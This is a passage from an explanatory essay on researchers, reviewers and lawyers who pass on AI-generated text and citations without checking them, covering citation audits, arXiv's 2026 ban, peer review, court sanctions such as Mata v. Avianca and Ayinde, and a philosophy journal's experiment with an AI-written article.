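Usually somebody did ask a model for the reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a test of ten commercial models, none of which produced a formal citation in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't request one. An author who asks for sources, gets a fabricated one and publishes it without looking it up has committed epistemic abdication, just as the researcher in version C did.

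An author who cites a nonexistent work may also have copied the reference from another paper. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works on Google Scholar that they couldn't link to any real publication but that other papers already cite. An author who copies one of these references is careless, but authors copied references carelessly long before language models existed. She has not delegated anything to AI, although an AI system may have invented the work for an earlier paper.

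Another possible source is a paper mill, a business that sells low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts. Topaz and colleagues noticed the same two authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. If those papers came from a mill, "abdication" is too mild a word, because people who put their names on a paper they bought are deceiving the journal about who did the research.

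The most innocent explanation is that the author read a real paper and a model garbled its title while formatting her bibliography. Nature reports that AI-generated references often combine fragments of real publications, and quotes a researcher who says human and machine errors can overlap. In that case, the author failed to check her reference list, but she did examine her evidence and could tell a reader which paper she meant.

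*Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* rules out plagiarism, since an author who cites a fabricated reference isn't taking anyone's work, but proposes that some cases could still be research misconduct because the citations function as data. The proposal makes sense for a systematic review, where the studies are the data and an invented study may change the result. It is harder to apply when the fabricated reference is in an introduction and supports something everybody in the field already accepts.

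A list of real references, though, is weak evidence that anyone read them. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus. He concludes that such tools almost never invent a reference, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. They can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. If the researcher in version C switched to one of these tools and kept submitting drafts without reading them, both audits would show an improvement.

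Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of false citation more common than the kind they measured, and harder to detect. Neither audit can detect unexamined analysis or interpretation. The statistician who passed on a model's analysis without looking at it could have had a perfect reference list. So one paper in 277 isn't an estimate of how many biomedical papers involve epistemic abdication, and the true figure could be far higher.

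### arXiv's penalty

In May 2026, arXiv began treating such evidence as grounds for a ban. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty on X, and FlowingData (2026) reproduces his statement. arXiv's code of conduct already made each author fully responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it. Now, if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check a language model's output, arXiv bans them for a year. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will post them.

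Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) gives Dietterich's examples: a hallucinated reference, and comments that the model left in the text, such as an offer to change a summary or a note that the data in a table are illustrative and the author should fill in the real numbers. One offence is enough for a ban, but Dietterich told 404 Media, in remarks that Slashdot reposted, that a moderator must first document the problem and the section chair must confirm it, and that authors can appeal.

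Dietterich's reason for the penalty is that if the authors didn't check what the model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a mathematics paper with an invented reference in its introduction may still contain a correct proof, which readers can check themselves. His reasoning is much better for experimental papers. Readers can't see whether the authors ran the experiment properly, and believe the results because they assume the authors were careful. If a table still contains instructions to insert the real numbers, readers can no longer assume that, and they can't tell which other tables the authors checked.

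Futurism (2026) collected some of the objections. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, asked whether arXiv expects every author to check every citation, even one in a language the author can't read or on a technical subject only a co-author understands.

Miller is right that such a demand would be unreasonable, for much the same reasons Levy gives for letting each author answer only for their own contribution. But the penalty for fabricated references wouldn't normally apply in Miller's example, because if the co-author who reads the language had opened the source, it would exist. Authors who don't read the language can also search for a title and see whether it turns up.

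His objection does raise a problem with punishing the whole team. Suppose four authors reasonably relied on a fifth to write the literature review, and she pasted it from a chatbot. Only she has abdicated, but all five may lose access to arXiv for a year. The threat of this penalty may usefully encourage co-authors to ask one another who has checked what, but the penalty is still unfair to someone who asked and got a false answer.

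arXiv doesn't apply joint responsibility in every case. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that it holds co-authors jointly responsible only if they all consented to the paper. This partly answers a worry, which The Decoder reports, that someone could get a rival banned by listing him as an author without his knowledge. And if a member of a collaboration of thousands submits an offending paper, arXiv would let the collaboration find and sanction that person. Most physicists would think it absurd to ban three thousand people for one person's paste. It is hard to see why the innocent members of a team of five should get less consideration, when it would take far less work to find out which of them was at fault.

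Other critics think the penalty is out of proportion. Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher at the Donders Institute, accepts that false citations are more serious, but says a prompt left in a long supplement can be a harmless copying mistake in an otherwise good paper. He also considers the peer-review requirement a permanent punishment for one sloppy act.

Ambrogioni seems right that the cases differ. A leftover "would you like me to make any changes?" shows that nobody proofread the passage after pasting it, but the author may have checked its content beforehand. An invented reference is worse, and a table of invented data is worse still. Matching the penalty to the severity would be fairer, though it would give arXiv's volunteer moderators more to decide.

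His charge that the punishment is permanent has weakened since he made it. In July, Sigurðsson explained that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, that arXiv requires peer-reviewed papers only in some cases, and that it typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. Banned authors can still publish in journals, but a year without arXiv is a serious loss in physics or computer science. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, says in Times Higher Education that in some fields having a paper on arXiv now confers status in itself.

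Richardson mainly doubts whether arXiv can enforce the rule. Zhao and colleagues' estimates imply thousands of offending papers a year, and staff would have to judge each case and hear appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few offenders, he argues, authors will have little reason to change. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes the penalty because research has few ways of enforcing its many rules. She expects it to affect mainly paper mills.

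Even perfect enforcement would catch only authors who leave evidence. An author who wants to avoid a ban can look up each title, delete the model's comments, and still not read the paper. The penalty gives people a stronger reason to remove the signs of unexamined work than to examine it.

### Editors and the limits of assistance

Journal editors also have to deal with papers without such signs. *Algorithmic scholarship and academic evaluation* (Baciu, Mohan and Wilson, 2026) surveyed 18 editors and associate editors of business journals, out of 67 contacted, between September 2025 and January 2026. With so few replies, the answers can't show what editors in general believe, and editors with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

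The editors had three recurring concerns: that journals' policies conflict, that it is unclear who counts as an author and who is accountable, and that AI speeds up the production of papers. Baciu and colleagues note that most publishers and journals do not accept an AI system as an author and require disclosure, but that some prohibit drafting with AI while others allow it if it is documented. An author who has a model draft her discussion section and then checks every sentence could follow the rules at one journal and break them at another.

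Rules about drafting distinguish assistance from delegation by who wrote the words. This test is easy to state but, as with the trainee teachers' lesson plans, who wrote the words is weak evidence of who made the decisions. Baciu and colleagues propose that journals and universities ask authors to record their intellectual contribution as well as disclose their use of AI. Such a record could at least show who chose the studies that a paper discusses, and why. An author could also have a model write the record, so editors would sometimes need to ask her about it.

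Baciu and colleagues are also concerned about what universities reward. They call the weakening link between how many papers a person publishes and the intellectual work that went into them "metric distortion". Zhao and colleagues' results give some support to this. Authors who cited hallucinated works had published much less than their peers before 2023 but had nearly caught up by 2025. On SSRN, their output grew about three times as much as that of comparable authors. Some of this growth would be expected of people early in their careers, who usually publish more each year. But a promotion committee that counts papers would reward authors who saved time by not checking their work.

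### Peer review

Peer reviewers rarely remove fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Journals in the top tenth by impact had markedly lower rates and those in the bottom tenth had markedly higher ones, but rates did not fall steadily with impact in between.

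Topaz and colleagues cite evidence that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains some error, and conclude that verifying references isn't a standard part of peer review. The reviewers therefore did not necessarily abdicate their responsibilities. Authors have a duty to readers to check their references, and a publisher can do much of the checking with software before a reviewer sees the paper.

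A reviewer's main responsibility is to supply her own judgement of the manuscript. The editor could have used a model himself, but he wrote to her because he wanted an expert's opinion. She also has to keep the manuscript confidential.

Suppose a reviewer pastes a manuscript into a public chatbot without the authors' permission and sends the editor its report without reading it. She has breached confidentiality and committed epistemic abdication, because she was responsible for judging the paper and nobody did. The authors may spend months on revisions that no expert thought necessary.

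A more careful reviewer might run a model on her own computer, so that the manuscript never leaves it. She checks the six criticisms in the model's report against the paper, finds that all six are correct, and submits them. But the report omits that the control group was much older than the treatment group, and she missed this too because she was only checking the listed criticisms. Her recommendation to accept the paper after minor changes therefore depends on the model's selection of which problems to include. Unless she also considered for herself whether the study supports its conclusion, she has delegated the judgement that the editor wanted from her.

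A third reviewer reads the manuscript first, notes that the control group is too old, and has the same model turn her notes into polite English. She then checks that the report conveys what she meant. It may contain as much AI-written text as the second reviewer's report, but the judgement is hers. Forming that judgement before using the model also protects it from the model's influence. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment lacked this protection because they saw the AI's suggestion along with the image.

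An editor could waive some of these responsibilities. If the editor tells reviewers that they may submit a model's report once they have checked it for errors, the second reviewer has done what the editor asked, but the editor then needs to get an expert's overall judgement from somebody else. The editor can't waive confidentiality alone, because reviewers owe it to the authors too.

Reviews are also harder to audit than papers, since a report may cite nothing an editor could look up. He might instead look for wording typical of language models, as Zhao and colleagues did with abstracts. This method can roughly estimate how much AI-written text a large collection contains, but it would be a poor basis for accusing an individual reviewer. The second and third reviewers would look equally suspicious, and a first reviewer who told the chatbot to write informally might not look suspicious at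 all. The editor would learn more by asking each reviewer what she thought of the control group.

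## How have courts and other professions judged unexamined AI research?

Courts can investigate unexamined AI research more thoroughly than journals can. A lawyer has to show that the law supports her client, which in England and the United States usually means citing earlier court decisions. If she takes those decisions from a language model and some don't exist, her opponent has a strong incentive to find out. The judge can then question her under oath about what she did and publish her answers.

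Lawyers also had a clear duty to check their research long before language models existed, so judges have mostly applied existing rules to mistakes made with AI.

### The duty to inquire

In US federal courts, this duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs, files or later argues for a document certifies that she has made an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances" and that, as far as she knows, her legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. Someone who researches a point properly but gets it wrong hasn't broken it.

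Justice Scalia (1989), in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, explained for the US Supreme Court why the duty is personal. Northern Calloway had sued Marvel and others for using his film script without permission. The defendants had documents giving them the right to develop it, and Calloway's lawyer, Ray LeFlore, signed papers alleging that they had forged Calloway's signature. The trial judge found that the allegation had no basis in fact and that LeFlore had not investigated it enough. He ordered LeFlore's firm to pay $100,000, and later made LeFlore himself responsible for half. The Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge could punish the firm.

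Scalia held that a judge could punish only the person who signed. Partners normally answer for one another's work, and the law usually lets people delegate, but he thought Rule 11 was an exception. A lawyer who signs a document vouches that it is sound and that he has applied his own judgement to it. Scalia called this the signer's "personal, nondelegable responsibility", which he can't leave to a trusted subordinate or a partner. The following term, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a client who signs a document bears the same responsibility, even if she has a lawyer.

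Justice Marshall disagreed about the firm's responsibility. He accepted that a signature gives the court one person who can answer questions about a document, perhaps years later, but he thought a lawyer might be more careful if his mistakes could also cost his firm money. The current rule matches his view on this point and makes the firm jointly responsible with the signer in all but exceptional circumstances.

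A lawyer may still delegate the work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel noted that good lawyers properly get help from junior colleagues, students and databases, and that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. But Rule 11 is stricter than the norms for a literature review, where a colleague can take over the responsibility, as in version B. Under Rule 11 the responsibility stays with the lawyer, who must satisfy herself that the cases support the argument even if a colleague has read them all.

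### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata claimed that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The airline, Avianca, asked the court to dismiss the case because he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing.

Steven Schwartz did the research, but he wasn't entitled to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the documents. Schwartz's firm had only limited access to federal cases, and he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a kind of super search engine. He told it to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, then kept asking for supporting cases, which ChatGPT made up. Schwartz never had the full text of any of them. He looked for one, *Varghese v.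 China Southern Airlines*, couldn't find it, and relied on it anyway.

LoDuca had in turn delegated the research to Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. LoDuca read the document for flow and grammar, opened none of the cases, and signed it under penalty of perjury.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Castel then ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. Schwartz gathered the excerpts he had from ChatGPT and took them to LoDuca, who signed a sworn statement he had not helped prepare. Even a quick look at *Varghese* should have worried him, because it starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint that an airline had overbooked his flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". LoDuca and Schwartz did not admit that the cases came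 from ChatGPT until late May, almost three months after the original filing.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He did not require an apology, because he thought a compelled one would not be sincere.

Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, he could impose them only if he found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, which takes more than carelessness. He said that an inadequate inquiry might only be unreasonable, but LoDuca had made no inquiry at all. LoDuca had also falsely claimed to be on holiday to get more time. Schwartz's sloppy research alone would not have shown bad faith, but he knew the cases very probably didn't exist and avoided finding out.

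Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's brief. The fine is therefore a poor guide to how seriously he took the original failure to check. The epistemic abdication was complete when LoDuca filed the first document. If the lawyers had admitted the mistake in March, they would have begun to answer for it, but the court and Avianca would still have wasted time looking for the cases.

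Like the doctor who trusted a statistician's analysis, LoDuca didn't know that a model had done the work. But the doctor had no reason to doubt the statistician, whereas LoDuca had signed for the legal research himself and knew that Schwartz didn't practise in federal court.

### *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*

Two years later, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) gave the judgment of the High Court in London on two cases considered together, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments or the official law reports, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on research that somebody else did with AI. The court said their responsibility is the same as when they rely on a trainee's work or an internet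 search.

The second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, is the clearer example of abdication. Hamad Al-Haroun, who was claiming £89.4 million in damages, did legal research himself, partly with public AI tools. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, used it in a witness statement without checking it. Of the 45 citations in the documents before the court, 18 were to cases that don't exist, and many of the others didn't support the argument or contain the words quoted from them. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge considering the application.

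The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research instead of the other way round. It accepted that Hussain did not know the cases were fake, since nobody trying to deceive a judge would show her a decision she had never written. It still called his failure to check lamentable, and referred him and his firm to the solicitors' regulator.

*Ayinde* is harder to classify because nobody established that AI was involved. Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, drafted a homeless man's claim for temporary housing. She cited five cases that don't exist, and wrote that a statute required the council to house him while it reviewed his case, although the statute says only that the council "may". She denied using AI tools for her research, but later said she might have taken account of AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The court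 thought that either she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Only the second would be epistemic abdication, because deliberately citing fake cases deceives the court without delegating anything.

Victor Amadigwe of the Haringey Law Centre, the solicitor who had hired Forey, also had responsibilities. When the council's lawyer wrote that he couldn't find the five cases, Amadigwe asked Forey for copies but never received them. He then approved her draft reply, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors", and asked only that she change "I" and "me" to "we".

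An earlier judge had ordered Forey and the Law Centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. Sharp's court referred Forey and Amadigwe to their regulators. It asked the solicitors' regulator to consider how Amadigwe had responded to the council's letters and what he had done to make sure Forey was competent. The court considered the paralegal who had sent the reply not at fault, because she had passed every problem to a qualified lawyer and followed her supervisor's instructions.

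The court could also have started contempt proceedings against Forey, which can lead to two years in prison. It decided not to, partly because she was extremely junior and apparently working beyond her competence. It wanted the regulator to look at her supervision too, although her chambers disputed her claim that she had received very little. In future cases, the court expects to ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners have made sure their lawyers know about these duties. This is sensible, since supervisors can often see a trainee's limits better than the trainee can.

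### The 2026 ruling

Penalties can now be much harsher. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York. In June 2025, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. Judge Failla ordered him to explain, and his explanation, which appeared to be AI-generated, contained another false citation. While that matter was pending, he filed another brief that cited a nonexistent case.

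The lawyer said he had found cases through an internet search and then run his brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. Failla objected to his repeated refusal to verify the results, not to his using AI for research and writing. She held that even if she believed his whole account, he would have broken Rule 11 by submitting cases without reading them. An appeals court had already ruled in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on.

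In February 2026, Failla found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a decision on its merits. In October, she ordered the lawyer to personally pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

It makes sense to punish the lawyer, but his client also lost its chance to defend itself because of research it may never have seen. The innocent co-authors of a paper banned from arXiv are in a similar position. The client did at least choose this lawyer, and Failla had warned him before he submitted another fake case. Still, a court that wants to punish the lawyer should prefer penalties that fall on him. In *Mata*, Castel fined the lawyers and had them inform their client, which seems a better model where it works.

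Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) discusses another New York case, in which a lawyer let other people use his login for the court's filing system. They filed documents he had not written, reviewed or authorised, one of which still contained a line in which an AI tool offered a revised version of the text. Greenberg Traurig describes this as an abdication of his nondelegable Rule 11 duties, and explains that the court at first treated the AI text only as evidence of the abdication. This makes sense, because he would have failed in the same duty if the other people had written every word themselves. In June 2026, after more filings with invented cases, the judge granted the defendants' request for sanctions in full.

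### How many cases are there?

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of legal decisions involving AI hallucinations. According to Vaquill (2026), which sells legal software, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025.

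Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by generative AI. The material is usually a fake citation, but it can be another kind of argument. An opponent's allegation is not usually enough, though he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He doesn't try to count every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

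The database can't show how often lawyers leave AI research unexamined, because it misses fake citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers withdrew before a judge wrote about them. Some of the growth may also come from judges and opponents checking more carefully. Legal Reader reports a LawDistrict analysis which found that 60% of the database's US cases involved people representing themselves. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to October.

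Stanford CIS (2025) found that 56% of the lawyers' cases up to October 2025 involved the plaintiff's lawyers and 31% the defence. Most decisions didn't name the AI tool, but half of those that did named some version of ChatGPT. Lawyers who pay for specialist tools still have to check the output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time.

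Courts catch some errors that the audits of scientific papers could not. LawDistrict examined 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A search for the title would find only the invented cases. Lawyers find the other errors because they read the cases their opponents cite, whereas few readers of a literature review check its sources for mistakes.

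Lawyers can also leave factual claims unexamined. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony that a lawyer used in an appeal. To check it, the lawyer would have had to read the trial record, since a database of court decisions would not have helped.

### What counts as meeting the duty

Lawyers' duties depend on their role. A US lawyer who signs a document must make a reasonable inquiry and judge for herself whether the law supports it. In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority holds a solicitor accountable for work that others do on her behalf, and a barrister must not draft an argument that she doesn't consider properly arguable. In January 2024, the Bar Council, which represents barristers, issued guidance on AI that told them to verify what a language model produces and warned that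 misleading a court, even by accident, may be grossly negligent.

The English court seems to have left more room than Scalia did for one lawyer to rely on another. In principle, it requires lawyers who rely on other people's AI research to check it. But when it referred Amadigwe to the regulator, it asked about his choice of barrister and his response to the warnings, not about why he hadn't looked up every case before filing. So a solicitor with a competent barrister and no sign of trouble might have done enough, though the earlier judge in the case had held the whole legal team responsible for getting the document right.

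English judges have had guidance on AI since December 2023. They must check any information from an AI tool before relying on it, and must not enter information that isn't already public into a public tool. The guidance, updated in April 2025, says AI is a poor way to find new information that a judge can't verify independently, but may help remind her of something she would recognise as correct. This rule is useful for researchers too, because someone who already knows a field can spot a wrong answer much more easily than someone learning it from the model.

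Scholarly authors can divide responsibility among themselves more freely than lawyers who sign court filings. This is reasonable, because a lawyer can read a few dozen decisions in her own field, while a chemist may be unable to judge a co-author's statistics no matter how long she spends on them. Clinicians who sign AI-drafted notes are more like lawyers, because each signs alone and could check the note if her employer gave her the time.

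Courts have been less sympathetic to people who say they lacked the means to check. Forey said her chambers had no textbooks or subscription databases, and Sharp's court replied that she could have searched the National Archives' website or gone to a law library. The Law Centre was an overstretched charity, but the court thought lawyers who serve vulnerable people have even more reason to maintain professional standards. Public funding had also paid for the solicitor and the barrister in that case.

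Better prompts don't replace checking either. In *Zzaman*, a tax case, a man representing himself had used AI to write arguments that cited real but irrelevant decisions. The tribunal suggested several precautions, including telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure. Sharp's court doubted that this instruction would help much. In its view, the critical safeguard was to compare the output with an authoritative source.

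### Good faith

A lawyer's honest belief that the cases he cites are real reduces the penalty but doesn't remove his duty to check them. Hussain believed that the cases his client gave him were real. This protected him from contempt proceedings, which require that a person either knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, but he was still referred to his regulator. In the US, a judge who considers Rule 11 sanctions on her own initiative may need to find bad faith. If the opposing party requests sanctions, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the document, and after that unreasonable conduct can be enough.

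Honest belief can therefore excuse a lawyer here, but it doesn't remove the duty to check. Castel discusses *Braun*, an earlier case in which a junior lawyer escaped sanctions after relying on false information from a client and a law firm's files. She had no apparent reason to suspect the information was false. LoDuca and Schwartz could not use the same defence after Avianca told them that the cases couldn't be found.

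Some lawyers know the risks and still don't check. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a document with quotations that didn't exist. When someone pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks but left in his inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. This is a commentator's account of one case, but it fits the complaint by Sharp's court that guidance had failed, since English lawyers had received plenty of warnings before *Al-Haroun*.

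### Correct conclusions

Lawyers have also argued that fake citations don't matter if the legal point is right. Forey said that her legal principles were sound and that other cases supported them, and her side compared the fake citations to the wrong label on a tin of the right product. The court said this entirely missed the point. In *Bandla*, decided a few weeks earlier, a former solicitor who had cited 25 nonexistent cases made a similar argument. The judge was unconvinced and struck out his grounds of appeal, noting that he had never withdrawn or explained the citations, even after the other side pointed them out.

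Forey's legal claim was wrong too. She had told the court that the council had a duty when the statute gave it a choice, and the real case she later said she had meant concerned a different subsection. She believed her conclusion for much the same reason that she believed her citations, which is a good reason to be wary when somebody who didn't check their work argues that their conclusion is right even though the citations are false.

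A client can still win if the argument is right. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a course about AI, but granted part of his motion. Charlotin told the agency that some lawyers win despite citing invented cases because they are right on the merits. Judges in these cases treat the client's rights and the lawyer's conduct separately, which is fairer to the client than a default judgment.

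Being right may still affect how severely a court treats the lawyer, because the factors Sharp lists include the impact on the case and the time and money other people have spent. But the council's lawyers in *Ayinde* had to search for five cases that didn't exist, and would have had to even if all of Forey's legal points had been sound.

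## If the output is correct, has a responsibility still gone unmet?

Suppose every sentence in version C is true. All forty sources exist, the model described them accurately, and the synthesis follows from them. The researcher still submitted the review without reading it, but it won't mislead anybody.

Whether the researcher failed in a responsibility depends on what she owed her readers. If she owed them only a correct review, she has met her responsibility. If she also owed it to them to check the review, or to explain when asked why she left out a study, a correct review isn't enough.

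### Right by luck

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) points out that a person can believe something true by accident, for instance by guessing. The researcher was similarly lucky, because she would have submitted the draft just as readily if six of the references had been fabricated.

Duties of care concern what people do, and only indirectly how things turn out. A pharmacist who hands over a bottle without reading the label has done her job badly even if it contains the right medicine. She is supposed to read the label because the bottle is occasionally wrong, and she can't tell when without looking. Similarly, presenting an unchecked claim breaks Stoyanov and Ilieva's rule even if the claim is correct, because the rule doesn't include truth as a condition.

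The researcher may have been luckier than she realises. If a model describes each paper correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets all forty right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

With a better model, luck would matter less. At 99.99% accuracy per paper, the chance of a perfect review would be 99.6%. But if the researcher hadn't tested the model, she would still be lucky to have chosen such a good one.

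The risk came to nothing, which is a fair reason to blame her less and to leave the review in print. But she can't rely on that next time, because she can't know in advance which drafts she can safely leave unread.

### What a signature tells readers

Readers also get evidence from the name on a paper. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* presents the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that the fact that an expert wrote a text is a reason to think its arguments deserve attention, even if a model could have produced exactly the same words. He calls this evidence about evidence. Readers need it because they have little time and often can't judge the details outside their own specialty.

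In version C, the text is true, but the researcher's name on it is misleading. Readers will assume that somebody has read the forty papers, and some will therefore decide not to read the papers themselves.

Dale E. Miller objected in the comments that a journal already provides this assurance. He said human authorship might help him choose between unpublished papers on the internet, but publication in *Ethics* would be such strong evidence of quality that it would hardly matter who wrote the paper. Another commenter replied that quality varies a lot even at top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the reviewers have. Miller's objection is weaker for literature reviews than for philosophy, because peer reviewers rarely check references and a journal's approval therefore rests partly on the assumption that the author checked them.

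A signature also identifies someone other researchers can correct. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* argues that academic publication exists mainly to expose results to the criticism of qualified peers, which matters even if the claims are true. Authors who compose their own paragraphs work out how their ideas support one another, so when a critic refutes one idea, they can revise it without giving up the rest. Version C's author could only pass the criticism on to the model.

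This is a good argument for authorial warrant, the ability to understand and defend one's claims, but a weaker one for writing every sentence oneself. A researcher who took apart a model's draft and rebuilt its argument could probably answer critics too. Schwitzgebel doubts that reading a draft can replace writing one, since people easily accept a word that is only approximately right. He may be right about some philosophical prose, where a slight change of wording can change the claim. His concern seems less important for a sentence reporting how many patients a trial enrolled.

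Some venues have begun to ask for the assurance directly. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required papers in its 2026 position-paper track to be substantially human-written, and decided to request evidence of substantial human engagement for 123 submissions (12.7%). Eli Alshanetsky, another *Daily Nous* commenter, warns that if editors require human authorship without a public way to verify it, they would have to rely on pledges and their own sense of what sounds human, which would favour authors they already trust.

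### The philosophers' dispute

In August 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre, 2026) reports that the journal wanted to provoke debate about the nature of scholarship. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares himself to a domineering supervisor who writes a paper with a doctoral student. He developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. The article lists him as its only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgements.

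Later that month, the journal prohibited AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the journal's explanation that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are few other ways to identify them. A correct article by Claude can add to knowledge, but it gives a hiring committee little evidence of whether Goldstein can write one.

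Goldstein's article differs from version C. He directed the work, examined the drafts and disclosed what Claude had done, so he doesn't seem to have abdicated any responsibility for its claims. The ban concerns a different responsibility, to submit work that shows the author's own ability, and Goldstein was open about not meeting it. Other authors may be less open. *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous, 2026) reports Maximilian Noichl's estimate that 12% of philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though the figure depends on the detection software and its settings.

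In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, the philosopher Daniel Kaufman says he thinks that philosophers who embrace AI have misunderstood their subject. He rejects the idea that philosophy exists to accumulate important truths and that it therefore doesn't matter how anyone arrives at them. Philosophers have disagreed about free will and morality for millennia, and he doesn't expect such truths to accumulate. He considers philosophy closer to literature than to science, so he thinks it is crucial where ideas come from and how their author expresses them.

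David Wallace replied that philosophy seems to settle nothing because the questions it settles stop being counted as philosophy. Philosophers once asked whether matter is made of atoms, and now physicists can answer. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero added that philosophers also accumulate knowledge of which arguments fail and why. Much of this work is trying objections against positions until one succeeds, and he expects AI to be very good at it.

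Wallace then asked whether *Elbow Room*, Daniel Dennett's book on free will, is valuable mostly for its influence on readers or for the process Dennett went through in writing it. If its value lies in its influence, a machine could do philosophy by producing an equally good text, though Wallace thinks none can yet. Mitchell-Yellin pointed out that the right answer may differ for authors and readers. An author who delegates her philosophy might lose most of what she values in it, while her readers lose nothing.

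In *Offloading to AI Means Not Doing Philosophy* (APA Blog, 2026), P. D. Magnus writes that he often starts a paper with a conclusion in mind, spells out the argument, and finds that he no longer believes the conclusion. Someone who gives a model the conclusion and lets it fill in the details never makes that discovery. Magnus considers the objection that this is harmless if she ends up believing the truth. Following John Stuart Mill, he answers that people who remember true claims without understanding what justifies them risk keeping only the words. He adds that in philosophy one can find a superficially persuasive argument for almost any position and for its opposite.

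Magnus's argument explains why correctness isn't enough when a text is supposed to express the author's own view. Suppose a philosopher submits an essay that a model wrote and she hasn't read, and it begins "I argue that punishment is never justified". Even if the thesis is true, that sentence is false, because she hasn't argued anything. The argument applies less to a review of trials of a blood-pressure drug, which contains few such sentences and isn't read for its author's views.

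In *Perils of the New Armchair Scholarship*, Cohen (2026) extends the complaint beyond philosophy, comparing academics who rely too heavily on AI to nineteenth-century scholars who wrote about the world without engaging deeply with it.

### The case for judging only the result

The philosopher N. Ángel Pinillos imagines a medical journal that rejects a paper containing the cure for a deadly disease because AI produced it. Everyone would call this a grave mistake, and he asks why philosophy should be different. Bloom quotes him in *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?* and considers a milder case, in which a human author uses AI to find literature, anticipate objections and improve the prose. If experts would prefer this version in a blind comparison with one written without AI, Bloom thinks refusing to use AI would be irresponsible, just as choosing the second-best statistical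 test would be.

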